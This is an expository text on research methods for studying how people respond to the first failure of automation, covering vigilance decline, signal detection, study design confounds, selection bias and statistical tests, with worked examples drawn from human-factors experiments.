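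Excluding participants who say afterwards that they suspected a failure can distort the result badly. In a hypothetical study of 20 people, ten suspected a failure beforehand and ten did not. Five people in each group missed it, so suspicion made no difference. Afterwards, three of the unsuspecting people who caught the failure say that they had suspected it, and two of the suspicious people who missed it say that they had not. Excluding everyone who reports suspicion leaves two people who caught the failure and seven who missed it. The miss rate among these apparently unsuspecting participants is 78%, while the true rate is 50%.

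Even very recent memories can be wrong. In the life-support experiment with 88 students, five people checked every necessary reading and still accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues found that four of the five could not correctly report moments later what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. The researchers could identify these errors because the computer had logged the readings, but no log records what a participant expected.

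Among people who worked for two hours before the aid's first error, trust ratings rose over the first three blocks, then fell slightly below their starting level after the wrong diagnosis. A researcher who asked about trust only at the end could have concluded that these people never trusted the aid much.

Debriefing also lets researchers correct anything untrue they told participants. If they explain immediately, participants can pass the explanation on to people who haven't yet taken part. Waiting until the last participant has finished avoids this but leaves people misinformed for longer.

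Researchers can avoid hindsight by measuring expectation before the failure, if they can do so without raising suspicion. Manzey and colleagues hid their question about trust in the aid among the items of an 18-item questionnaire. Griffiths and colleagues asked about trust, workload, fatigue and engagement every three minutes, so that only one set of questions in five preceded a failure. Recording behaviour is even less intrusive. In Bahner and colleagues' study, students who had experienced failures in training requested about 19 pieces of information a minute during quiet periods before the aid's first miss in the test, while those who had only heard the warning requested about 14.

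Trust and checking are only indirect signs of whether participants expect a failure, but asking them how likely the automation is to fail would suggest that it might. Researchers could instead ask a separate group that gets the same instructions and trials but stops just before the failure. Their answers would show how many people were expecting a failure, without influencing the participants who experience it.

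## Did people miss the failure because it was first or because it came late?

Researchers put the first failure after a long reliable run so that participants get used to automation that works. But during the run, which may involve watching a screen for an hour, people also tire, lose alertness and gain practice. Any of these changes could cause them to miss the failure, as could never having seen the automation fail before.

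Psychologists call the loss of alertness the vigilance decrement. People who watch for occasional signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, and that at least half of it happens within 15 minutes. Some participants in the life-support experiments worked for two hours before the aid's first error, which is long enough for the whole decline.

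Automated driving produces the same pattern. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants monitored the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. Their detection rate fell steeply, their reactions slowed, and they rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful. The hazards they missed late in the drive were not the first they had faced, so lateness alone can produce misses that would look like a first-failure effect in an experiment with a single failure.

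Practice should have the opposite effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1961 symposium report that observers who practised from one day to the next detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms. In an automation experiment, practice can also make the participant's other tasks easier, leaving more attention for the automation.

However, people do not necessarily give that attention to the automation. In Bailey (2004), *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring displays for failures. One of the two experiments tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants kept getting worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience. In the published account, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable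 systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also reported that participants performed worse on the more demanding monitoring tasks.

The net bias can therefore go in either direction. Suppose again that at any given moment, people would miss 48% of first failures and 29% of later ones. Each participant experiences one failure after 20 minutes and another after an hour. If lost alertness adds 10 points to the miss rate by the second failure and practice subtracts 4, people miss 35% of second failures, and the apparent effect shrinks from 19 points to 13. If lost alertness adds only 4 points and practice subtracts 10, they miss 23%, and the apparent effect grows to 25 points.

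The biases reverse if the first failure comes second, as when researchers compare it with manual work from earlier in the day. Lost alertness then exaggerates the first-failure effect, and practice hides it.

### Part of the decline may be a change in expectation

The vigilance decrement may partly consist of the effect that first-failure researchers want to measure, so measuring the decrement separately and subtracting it could remove some of that effect.

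Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons why people detect fewer signals. They may have lost sensitivity, meaning that they are worse at telling a signal from its background. Or they may have adopted a stricter criterion, meaning that they need more evidence before they respond. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose participants at first detect 80% of signals and raise a false alarm on 10% of the occasions without one. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Later they detect 60% and raise false alarms on 3%, which gives 0.25 + 1.88, again about 2.1. They can tell signals from background as well as before but have become more reluctant to report them. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 10%, d′ would have fallen to about 1.5, and the same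 drop in detection would have meant a loss of sensitivity.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that the criterion often becomes stricter with time on task, but researchers still dispute how often sensitivity falls. The criterion may become stricter because participants at first overestimate how frequent signals are, then adjust their responses to the true frequency. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation.

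Applied to automation, the explanation is that people learn from each success that failures are rare, so they become slower to believe the signs of a failure. This is also a common explanation of the first-failure effect. A researcher who subtracts the entire decline in performance over time may therefore remove part of the first-failure effect along with the effect of fatigue.

Detection rates alone can't show how much of the decline is a loss of sensitivity and how much is a stricter criterion, as *Beyond detection rate* argues for vigilance research in general. Measuring false alarms as well is useful because participants can raise them throughout the session, for example by rejecting correct advice or taking over from an autopilot that is working properly. But false alarms help only if participants make enough of them. When they are already close to zero, they can't fall much further,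 so a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity.

### Run length, pace and time on task

Even if alertness and practice cancelled out, researchers would have trouble finding out what a long reliable run does to people. Within an unbroken session,

run length = trial pace × time on task

Suppose two groups work at the same pace, but one completes 40 correct trials in 20 minutes before the failure and the other completes 120 in 60 minutes. If more people in the second group miss the failure, the cause could be the 80 extra successes or the 40 extra minutes.

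The experimenter could give both groups 20 minutes, but then the second group has to complete six trials a minute. If both groups get 40 trials and one takes an hour, that group slows to one trial every 90 seconds. The number of trials equals the trial rate times the duration, so the experimenter can't change one of the three without changing at least one other.

Running all four combinations doesn't solve the problem either. The miss rates in this table are invented:

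| Correct trials before the failure | Minutes | Trials per minute | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 30% |
| 120 | 60 | 2 | 50% |
| 120 | 20 | 6 | 45% |
| 40 | 60 | 0.67 | 35% |

Let R be the number of percentage points that tripling the run length adds to the miss rate, T the number that tripling the time adds, and P the number that tripling the pace adds. If the effects simply add up, comparing each of the last three rows with the first gives

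R + T = 20

R + P = 15

T − P = 5

The third equation is the first minus the second, so it adds no information, and two equations cannot determine three unknowns. If pace has no effect, R is 15 and T is 5, and the long run of successes causes most of the extra misses. If tripling the pace adds 15 points, R is 0 and T is 20, and the number of successes has no effect. Both accounts fit the four miss rates perfectly, and recruiting more participants would not help to choose between them.

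To get further, the researcher has to assume something about pace, and there is no simple rule in vigilance research. Klein and Feltmate describe a meta-analysis by See and colleagues that covered 138 experimental conditions. A faster pace went with a much larger loss of sensitivity over time in some kinds of task and a modestly smaller loss in others. The larger loss occurred, for example, in tasks where people compare a physical signal with a remembered standard, such as noticing that a repeated tone has become slightly louder. An assumption about pace that suits one automated system may therefore be wrong for another.

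Breaks can partly separate run length from time on task, because run length keeps growing across a break while time on task starts again. One group could complete 40 trials in a single 20-minute block, and another 120 trials in three such blocks with half-hour rests between them. Both groups would work at the same pace and meet the failure at the end of a 20-minute block. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, so the two groups might be about equally alert. But the second group would still have had 40 more minutes of practice and a much longer day, and people might not experience three separate blocks as one long reliable run.

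The same research suggests that experimenters sometimes interrupt the decline unintentionally. In one vigilance experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Griffiths and colleagues asked people about trust and fatigue every three minutes during their air traffic task, which may have had a similar effect. Urging people to pay attention did nothing to prevent the decline in Mackworth's experiments, so an experimenter can't make up for a long session by telling people at the start to stay alert.

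### Molloy and Parasuraman's early and late failures

In an ordinary vigilance experiment, a late signal usually comes after several others. Loeb and Binford (1970) tried to isolate the effect of time by presenting only one signal in each of five sessions. No signal followed another within a session, whether it came early or late. But only the signal in the first session was a participant's first, so four-fifths of the observations came from people who had already been through a session with a signal in it.

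Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, applied the idea to automation. They divided 36 students into three groups of 12. The first group performed three flight-simulation tasks at once: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. The second group only monitored the engines, and the third did a simple visual vigilance task. After practice, each student completed two 30-minute sessions, each with one failure in either the first or last ten minutes.

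In the multitask group, 83% of the students detected the engine malfunction during manual practice, but only 58% detected the failure when automation handled the engines. More students in this group caught the failure when it came early than when it came late. The simple vigilance group also did better when the failure came early, but the group that only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods.

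The simple vigilance task result matters most for judging the effect of lateness, because those students had no flight tasks competing for their attention. Late failures can evidently be harder to catch even without the workload that researchers usually blame for complacency. But the engine-monitoring group showed no such decline, so a researcher cannot use the size of the decline in one task to correct the results of another.

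The gap of 25 points between manual practice and automation is harder to interpret. Manual practice always came first, so the students were more practised and possibly more tired by the time they worked with automation. The true drop due to automation was more than 25 points if practice had the stronger influence, and less if fatigue did. Balancing the order would have helped with both problems, but students who started with the automated sessions would then have encountered the automation failures before doing the manual work.

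The 83% is also uncertain. It matches 10 of 12 students, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 52% to 98%. The number of practice misses that Molloy and Parasuraman report does not match their percentages, so 10 may not be the right count.

The failure was also not entirely new to the students. Training included eight signals, which taught them what to look for and may have led them to expect more. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this with a second practice block that contained only one signal. The block gave students some experience of long stretches without a signal and made the manual condition more comparable with the automated sessions, but it could not undo their experience with the first eight signals.

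Each student also met two failures in the test. Molloy and Parasuraman counterbalanced the order so that early and late failures were equally likely to come first. Without this precaution, the early failures might mostly have been first failures and the late ones second failures. The early–late difference is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of lateness, averaged over first and second failures. It cannot estimate the first-failure effect, because the counterbalancing was meant to remove that effect from the comparison.

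The check for order effects comes closer to testing whether being first mattered. Molloy and Parasuraman found no order effects, but this does little to rule out a substantial first-failure effect. If being first raised the miss rate from 29% to 48%, the comparison would have had only about 40% power to detect the difference, even if they pooled all 36 students and the two sessions were as informative as two separate samples. Within one group of 12, the power would have been far lower. Students who missed the failure in the first session might also have entered the second still thinking that the automation was perfect, which would make the two sessions more alike.

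Small groups are also a problem for the early–late comparison. A student who catches both failures, or misses both, provides no evidence that timing matters. In a group of 12, an exact paired test can show a significant decline only if at least six students catch only the early failure, and six is enough only if nobody catches only the late one (p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = .031). The detection rate must therefore fall by at least 50 percentage points, so a significant decline in a single group probably overstates the true one.

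The late failures came after both more time at work and a longer run of correct automation. Molloy and Parasuraman's design can show that late failures are harder to catch, but not how much of the difficulty is due to each factor.

### Does a late failure damage trust more?

Other researchers have varied the timing of failures and found conflicting effects on trust. *How Can I Trust You?*, the driving study with 40 inexperienced participants, reviews two earlier experiments on automation outside cars. In one, late failures damaged trust more, and in the other, early failures did.

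The two experiments may contradict each other because they measured trust differently. The first used a questionnaire after the session, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds. The second added up the changes in trust that participants reported during the session. The driving researchers point out that this method can miss much of the loss and recovery after a late failure, because the session ends before participants have given enough ratings.

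An invented example shows how the same reaction could produce both findings. Participants rate their trust ten times and normally give it a 5. A failure lowers the next rating to 3, and each later rating rises by half a point until it is back to 5. If the failure comes just before the third rating, four ratings are below 5, by 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, for a total loss of 5 points, and trust has fully recovered by the end. If it comes just before the tenth, the total loss is only 2 points, but the final rating is 3. Researchers who add up the losses would therefore conclude that the early failure did more harm, while those who use only a questionnaire at the end would conclude the opposite.

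The driving researchers avoided both problems by comparing each person's trust just before and just after the failure. The failure was a strong swerve into the neighbouring lane that lasted about 20 seconds and happened twice. At the 130 km/h speed limit, the early group met the first swerve roughly two minutes into the drive and the late group roughly ten minutes in. Trust fell by an average of 31% after the early failure and 35% after the late one (p = .63).

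With 20 people per group, this result doesn't show that timing is irrelevant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop about 12 percentage points smaller after a late failure to one 19 points larger. The two groups also differed little in timing. All the participants had already completed two automated drives of about 15 minutes each, so the comparison was between about 32 and 40 minutes of automated driving, with short breaks in between. Because participants might experience the drives as one long session, the researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system. Even so, the second drive had included four slight swerves in heavy rain, so the strong swerves may not have completely surprised either group.

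More importantly for first-failure research, the study compared trust after early and late failures. A driver can notice a swerve immediately and lose a lot of trust, or miss a subtle failure and lose none, so equal drops in trust do not imply that drivers are equally likely to detect early and late failures.

### Randomising the moment and adding a manual group

A better way to study lateness is to give each person one failure and time it at random, say after 10 or 50 minutes. Random assignment makes the groups comparable in skill and initial trust, apart from chance differences. Every observation is also a first failure, so the comparison does not mix lateness with experience of an earlier failure. Past participants also can't tell future ones exactly when the failure will come. If 30% of people miss the early failure and 55% miss the late one, the experimenter can estimate that 40 more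 minutes of reliable automation raise the miss rate for a first failure by 25 percentage points.

The 25-point increase still combines the effects of fatigue, practice and growing reliance on the automation. A manual group can help separate these. Its members do the same job for the same length of time without automation, as some of Thackray and Touchstone's participants did in simulated air traffic control, and face the same critical event after 10 or 50 minutes. If 20% of them miss it early and 35% miss it late, the 15-point rise suggests that about 15 of the 25 points come from time at work and the other 10 from something the automation adds.

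The subtraction works only if the manual group is equally tired, and equal time doesn't guarantee that. After 50 minutes, the manual group might be more exhausted and the automation group more disengaged, as Bowden and colleagues' participants were. The manual group also handles many events itself, so it gets practice that the automation group lacks. Measuring fatigue in both groups would show whether they differ, although asking too often could interrupt the decline. The 10-point remainder is also an interaction, so the design needs a very large sample.

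Even this design would not isolate the effect of a failure being the first, because nobody in the automation group has already seen one. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, half of the participants had already seen a failure. Both halves had worked for about the same time when the critical error came, so how late it came is not a plausible explanation for the 16-point gap between them.

Their experiment also allows a small comparison of early and late failures among people who had seen no earlier error. Six of 22 followed the wrong advice when it came after five correct diagnoses, and three of 22 did when it came after twenty. If fatigue and growing reliance were the main causes of error, the longer session should have been worse. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = .46 by Fisher's test), and the longer session gave people more time and practice as well as a longer run of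 correct diagnoses. But the result does not support the assumption that a first failure always becomes harder to catch the longer the automation has worked.

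## What should responses to a first failure be compared with?

To test the claim in Wickens's NASA talk that people respond worst to the first failure, researchers can compare a person's first response with the same person's responses to later failures, or with their performance on routine trials, when the automation works. They can also compare it with the performance of other people who do the task manually or have already seen their automation fail.

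Comparing the first failure with routine trials shows how much worse people perform when the automation fails, whatever the cause. Adding a group that does the task manually shows how much of this drop comes from having relied on automation and how much from the difficulty of the event itself. But people who rely on automation might handle every failure badly, so neither comparison shows that being first matters. To test that, researchers need to compare the first failure with later failures, either in the same people or in others.

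### Several answers from one experiment

*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) provides data for three of these comparisons. Forty students with no air traffic control training watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice conflicts, which occurred when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students, assigned at random, had a computer aid that announced conflicts. The experimenters had warned them that it would probably miss a few. It missed two, one about 15 minutes into the session and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The other students searched for conflicts without an aid.

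A student who did not respond to a pair within 90 seconds had missed it. The two groups did as follows on the conflicts that the aid missed:

| | First failure of the aid | Second failure of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection time, aided | 28.2 s | 26.0 s |
| Average detection time, unaided | 14.1 s | 23.9 s |
| Misses, aided | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Misses, unaided | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

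On routine trials, aided students took 6.6 seconds to find a conflicting pair that the aid had announced. They took 21.6 seconds longer when the aid first failed to announce one. But an unannounced pair is harder for anyone to find, and the unaided students took 14.1 seconds to find the same pairs. So 7.5 of the 21.6 extra seconds reflect the harder search, and the other 14.1 seconds reflect some effect of having had the aid.

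The aided students do not seem to have watched the screen less than the other group. Both groups also had to notice when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, an event the aid never announced. They noticed these changes about equally fast, and nobody missed one.

At the second failure, the aided students were only 2.1 seconds slower than the unaided ones, and the difference was not significant. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the gap to grow as students relied more on the aid over the session. A first-failure effect would produce this pattern of a large gap at the first failure and a small one at the second.

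However, the gap shrank mainly because the unaided students slowed down by 9.8 seconds, while the aided students sped up by only 2.2 seconds. If two hours of work would have slowed both groups equally, then experience of the first failure saved the aided students 12 seconds. That assumption is doubtful because the aid had spared them most of the searching, so they may have been less tired. The estimate is also imprecise. The reported variances give a rough 95% interval from −3 to 27 seconds, treating the gaps at the two failures as independent.

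Comparing the aided students only with themselves gives another result, which depends on the measure. They responded 2.2 seconds more slowly to the first failure than to the second, which suggests a small first-failure effect. But none of them missed the first failure and a quarter missed the second, so the effect on the miss rate is −25 percentage points.

The two measures disagree because the average times evidently leave out the misses. If Thackray and Touchstone had counted each miss as 90 seconds, the five misses would have contributed 450 of the 520 seconds behind the aided group's second average. The other 15 students would then have averaged less than five seconds, faster than students found pairs that the aid had announced. Counting misses as 90 seconds raises the aided group's second average from 26.0 to 42.0 seconds, so these students handled the second failure worse than the first.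 On the same measure, the unaided group's average rose from 14.1 seconds for the first of these conflicts to 37.1 for the second. Late conflicts were harder for both groups, and without the unaided group a researcher could mistake this for a first-failure effect in reverse.

The experiment gives modest support for a first-failure effect on speed and none for an effect on misses. Thackray and Touchstone emphasised that overall detection rates were nearly equal, at 87.5% with the aid and 90% without it. They suggested that students who saw themselves as a backup to the computer had tried to stay attentive.

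### What a manual group leaves open

Many researchers define the performance loss from an automation failure by comparison with manual work. Griffiths and colleagues, for example, describe operators as slower or less accurate after a failure than when they do the task without automated support.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which 18 of 42 students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, also had a manual group. Of its 14 members, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not unusually difficult. The error rates were 43% with the aid and 7% without it (p = .02 by Fisher's test). By the time this fault occurred, the manual group had diagnosed 18 more faults by hand than the aided students, but its accuracy had improved only slightly, so the extra practice probably explains little of the gap.

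The 36-point gap is good evidence that wrong advice misleads people. But the aid in this experiment was wrong only once, so the gap cannot show whether the first piece of wrong advice misleads people more than the fifth would.

The same question arises for *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), which researchers cite in support of the first-failure effect. According to Manzey and colleagues, it compared several kinds of decision aid with an unaided condition. Wrong recommendations made decisions less accurate than unaided ones, most of all when the aid recommended a specific best option. This result could occur whether the first wrong recommendation caused most of the loss in accuracy or each caused an equal loss. Only results broken down by order of failure could support a first-failure effect.

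Researchers cite *Pilot Maneuver Choice and Workload in Free Flight*, by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu (2002), as evidence against the effect. If such evidence is a finding of no difference between first and later failures, its strength depends on the number of pilots. For example, a null result from ten pilots who each experienced two failures would not rule out a large effect.

### When the second failure is still a surprise

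Comparing each person's first and second failures seems to avoid the need for a separate group, but it introduces carry-over, the influence of one failure on how a participant handles the next. Researchers want to measure some of this carry-over, since people who have noticed a failure should be readier for another. But people who miss the first failure and never find out about it may learn nothing from it, so the failure recorded as their second is effectively their first.

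This shrinks the measured effect. Suppose people miss 48% of failures when they have never noticed one and 29% when they have. Everyone faces the first failure unprepared, so 48% miss it. If those people remain unaware of it, they miss the second failure at the same rate, while the rest miss it at the lower rate:

0.48 × 48% + 0.52 × 29% ≈ 38%

The measured effect is then about 10 percentage points, although noticing a failure lowers a person's miss rate by 19 points. All the aided students in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment noticed the first failure, so the problem does not arise with them, but in other tasks it could halve the measured effect.

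People who notice the first failure bring both practice and wariness to later ones. The difference between responses to first and later failures therefore reflects practice, wariness, and time on task.

### Why researchers should not exclude people who missed the first failure

Selection bias can produce an apparent first-failure effect where none exists if researchers try to correct for carry-over by analysing second failures only for people who noticed the first.

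Suppose 100 people each experience two automation failures. Fifty are careful and miss 20% of failures, and 50 are careless and miss 80%. Nobody learns anything from the first failure. At the first failure, 10 careful people and 40 careless people miss it, so the miss rate is 50%. The other 40 careful people and 10 careless people notice it.

The researcher now looks only at these 50 people. Eight of the 40 careful people and eight of the 10 careless ones miss the second failure, so the miss rate is 16 out of 50, or 32%. This is 18 points lower than at the first failure only because the first failure sorted people, leaving a sample in which four out of five are careful. The researcher could mistake the drop for an effect of experience.

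In general, if nobody learns and a person's two outcomes are independent given that person's own miss probability, then

miss rate at second failure among those who noticed the first = m − V / (1 − m)

where m is the average miss probability and V is the variance of miss probabilities between people. In the example, m is 0.5 and V is 0.09, which gives 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. The spurious improvement disappears only if everyone has the same miss probability, and a single first failure per person cannot show whether that is so.

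Across all 100 people, the miss rate would be 50% for both failures. Of the 50 people who missed the first failure, 34 (68%) would miss the second, compared with 32% of those who noticed the first. A researcher who compared these two subgroups could easily conclude that noticing a failure makes people far more vigilant.

Keeping everyone in the analysis therefore avoids selection but lets incomplete carry-over hide part of the effect. Excluding people solves the carry-over problem but introduces selection. A better solution is to tell every participant about the first failure as soon as it is over. Everyone then reaches the second failure knowing that the automation has failed, so the researcher has no reason to exclude anyone. The announcement may make people more watchful than discovering a failure on their own would, so the researcher should describe it alongside the result.

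### McNemar's test

When the same people experience both failures, the standard way to compare their yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which uses only the people whose two results differ.

Suppose 30 people each experience two automation failures. Five miss both, nine miss only the first, two miss only the second, and 14 notice both. The miss rate falls from 14 out of 30 (47%) for the first failure to 7 out of 30 (23%) for the second.

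The 19 people with matching results give no sign of whether order matters. If it makes no difference, each of the other 11 is as likely to have missed only the first failure as only the second, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to two:

p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹ = 134 / 2,048 ≈ .065

There is 1 way for none of the 11 people to fall on the smaller side, 11 ways for one to, and 55 ways for two to. The factor of two covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. The fall in the miss rate from 47% to 23% is therefore not quite significant. If one of the two people who missed only the second failure had instead noticed both, the split would have been nine to one and the p-value .021.

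The number of people with matching results changes the size of the difference but not the p-value. With 30 participants, the difference is seven out of 30, or 23 percentage points. If the same 11 people whose results differed came from a sample of 300, the p-value would still be .065, but the difference would be only 2.3 points. A study should report both the p-value and the difference.

Pairing can halve the number of participants needed. Detecting a fall from 48% to 29% with 80% power requires about 99 people who each encounter two failures, compared with about 198 people split evenly between two separate groups. This assumes that each person's two outcomes are independent and that everyone learns from the first failure. If people who miss the first failure remain unaware of it, the measured difference shrinks to about 10 points, and the paired design needs about 314 people.

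McNemar's test also avoids the selection problem as long as the researcher includes everyone. Of the 100 careful and careless people, 16 would miss only the first failure and 16 only the second, so the test would correctly show no sign of learning.

The test cannot explain a difference. In Thackray and Touchstone's aided group, five students missed only the second failure and none missed only the first, which gives p = .063. Adding the four unaided students who missed only the later conflict makes the split nine to none among all 40 students and lowers the p-value to .004. That is strong evidence that the later conflicts were easier to miss. But half of these students had no automation, so the result cannot show whether the aid's first failure was special.

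### People whose automation has already failed

The most direct comparison is between two randomly assigned groups, only one of which has experienced an earlier failure, that face the same critical failure at the same point in the session. Reichenbach and colleagues used this design in the life-support experiment with 88 students.

The analysis included everyone in each group, so responses to the first failure could not split careful and careless people into different samples. The alarm also stayed red after a wrong repair, which made the earlier failure hard to overlook.

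Even here, the experienced group had both learned that the aid could be wrong and practiced handling a wrong diagnosis. A third group could help separate these influences by watching a recording of the aid giving a wrong diagnosis, without having to handle it. If this group did as well as the experienced group, knowledge would probably explain most of the benefit. If it did no better than the group without an earlier failure, practice or personal experience would matter more.

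This design also needs more people than a paired one, and only half of them have their first failure at the critical moment. The experienced group has its first failures earlier, after a shorter period of reliable automation, so a researcher cannot simply pool those failures with the others.

### Why a group without failures is needed

Some researchers use "first failure effect" to mean the first failure's lasting influence on how people deal with the automation afterwards, as in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, an article on brain activity and trust in automation. People could handle a first failure perfectly and still distrust the system for an hour, or handle it badly without noticing and carry on as before. Measuring this influence requires a different baseline, namely people who have worked equally long without seeing a failure.

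An experiment with an industrial robot arm shows what can go wrong without such a group. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) asked 42 people to predict which of six coloured squares the arm was moving towards. On the robot's display, 14 people saw a pair of abstract eyes that looked at the target, 14 saw arrows pointing to it, and 14 saw a black screen.

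Everyone completed three blocks of trials. In the first block, which had 12 trials, the eyes and arrows were always right. In the second, which had 14, they pointed to the wrong square twice. In the third, they were always right again. Participants rated their trust in the robot before the first block and after each block.

Trust fell after the first block, which had no errors, then rose after the block with the two errors and again after the third. These changes did not differ significantly between the people who saw eyes or arrows and those who saw a black screen, and so no misleading cues. Without the black-screen group, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch might have had to explain why errors make people trust a robot more.

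A more likely explanation is that people were getting used to the arm. Its joints made it take a curved path to some targets, and 11 participants described its movement as faulty. One suggested that the robot was "faking" a move towards the wrong square. Participants probably mistook the curved paths for errors at first and later learned they were normal.

The misleading cues may have had little chance to affect trust, since only nine of the 28 people who could have seen them reported noticing them. With 14 people per group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest loss of trust among those nine. The group with the black screen differed from the others in having neither cues nor errors. A fourth group with eyes that were right on every trial would have been a closer match.

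Researchers can use a group without failures to measure how trust, checking and routine performance change over a session when nothing goes wrong. Because its members have no failure to miss, comparing miss rates still requires a group that meets the same critical event, either while doing the task manually or after an earlier failure.

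## Can the effect of being first be separated from the kind of failure?

A comparison of first and later failures is fair only if the failures are equally hard to catch. Suppose that an autopilot drifts off course without any signal and, an hour later, disconnects with a loud alarm. More participants miss the drift than the disconnection. The experimenter can't tell whether this is because the drift came first or because it was silent, since every participant experienced the failures in the same order. Recruiting more people for the same sequence would not separate the two effects.

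The remedy is to give half the participants the failures in one order and half in the other. This table shows invented miss rates for two types of failure:

| | Missed when first | Missed when second | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Type B | 30% | 20% | 10 |

A researcher who shows everyone failure A and then failure B sees the miss rate fall from 60% to 20%, a drop of 40 points. Being first adds 20 points to the miss rate for A and 10 for B, an average of 15. The miss rate is 30 points higher for A than for B when each comes first and 20 points higher when each comes second, an average of 25. So 15 of the 40 points are due to position and 25 to the kind of failure.

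With B first and A second, the miss rate rises from 30% to 40%. Someone who ran only this order would conclude that people handle their first failure better than their second. Averaging the changes from the two orders, a fall of 40 points and a rise of 10, gives a fall of 15 points, which is the correct position effect.

The first-failure effect is twice as large for A in percentage points, but the effects are equal in relative terms because both miss rates fall by a third between the first and second positions. Researchers who claim that failure type changes the first-failure effect should therefore say which scale they are using.

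If each person's two outcomes are independent, detecting the 15-point average effect of being first with 80% power takes about 75 people in each order. Detecting the 10-point difference in that effect between the two types takes about 670 in each order. That difference appears only in the total number of misses, which is 80 per 100 people who meet A first (60 + 20) and 70 per 100 who meet B first (30 + 40). Because this comparison is between separate groups, it gains nothing from testing each person twice.

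With only these two orders, everyone's second failure is also of a new type. The 40% for type A comes from people whose earlier failure was of type B, and people who had already met type A might do much better. To find out, the researcher needs two more groups, one that meets A twice and one that meets B twice.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) kept the failure's position constant and varied its type. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control system, either with a decision aid or, in a control group, without one. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then unexpectedly gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

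When the aid was correct, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Its failure worsened all three. People whose advice was missing took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attributed the errors after wrong advice to automation bias and the smaller losses after missing advice to complacency.

A plausible reason for the difference is that people who get no advice know they have to find the fault themselves, whereas people who get wrong advice can just accept it. Accepting wrong advice can also be quick, so an experiment that recorded only response times might make it look harmless.

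The experiment also improved on earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice, in which participants had more reason to expect one error than the other. Here both errors surprised participants after the automation had performed perfectly, so the result is good evidence that the type of failure strongly affects how well people cope with a first failure.

However, the experiment does not estimate the effect of being first, because no group encountered missing or wrong advice as a later failure. Its results fill only the "missed when first" column of the table above.

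Reichenbach and colleagues filled one row of such a table by presenting a wrong diagnosis as the first failure to some students and as the second to others. The two experiments can't simply be combined into a full table, because neither includes a group that experienced missing advice as a later failure, and their procedures differed.

Even with results for every combination, failures that share a label such as "missing" can differ in important ways. In Bahner and colleagues' study, no alarm sounded when the aid missed a fault, so students had to notice the problem from the readings alone. Missing advice is much easier to notice if an alarm has already sounded. Two experiments on "missing" automation can therefore produce very different miss rates.

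How visible a failure is also depends on the display. In the NASA talk, Wickens described an air traffic control experiment with 48 people experienced in such work. After several blocks of perfect advice, an aid recommended a manoeuvre that would avoid one conflict but put the aircraft in conflict with another. The radar screen showed traffic from above, which made conflicts between climbing or descending aircraft hard to see. Half the participants also had a side view that showed height, which made the error easier to see. They received the same wrong advice as the others but handled this first failure much better.

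### Two systems failing at once

According to Wickens, the wrong coordinates and the failed hazard warning in the robotic-arm experiment came on the same trial. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 participants act as payload specialists and move a simulated arm with varying amounts of automated help. More advanced automation improved performance and lowered workload when it worked, but led to severe losses when it failed.

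On the trial with both failures, the researchers counted how many participants hit the table in the arm's path or entered a forbidden zone around a hazard.

With two failures at once, a collision has more than one possible explanation. Suppose half the participants overlook the wrong path, and a working hazard warning would alert 80% of them in time. Then 10% of all participants would hit the table if only the path were wrong, and 50% would hit it if the warning failed too, so 40 of the 50 percentage points depend on the failed warning. If the warning stays silent, it may even reassure people that the path is safe, particularly if it has worked on every earlier trial.

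A compound failure is realistic, since serious accidents often involve more than one fault, but its miss rate doesn't measure how people respond to a wrong path alone. To separate the two faults, the experimenter could randomly assign participants to three groups: one with a wrong path and a working warning, one with a wrong path and a silent warning, and one with a silent warning when a hazard arises for some other reason.

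Li and colleagues' summary describes the design differently, with scenarios in which either the trajectory control or the hazard avoidance automation failed. If the same person experienced both failures on separate trials, the researchers would need to counterbalance the order of the failures.

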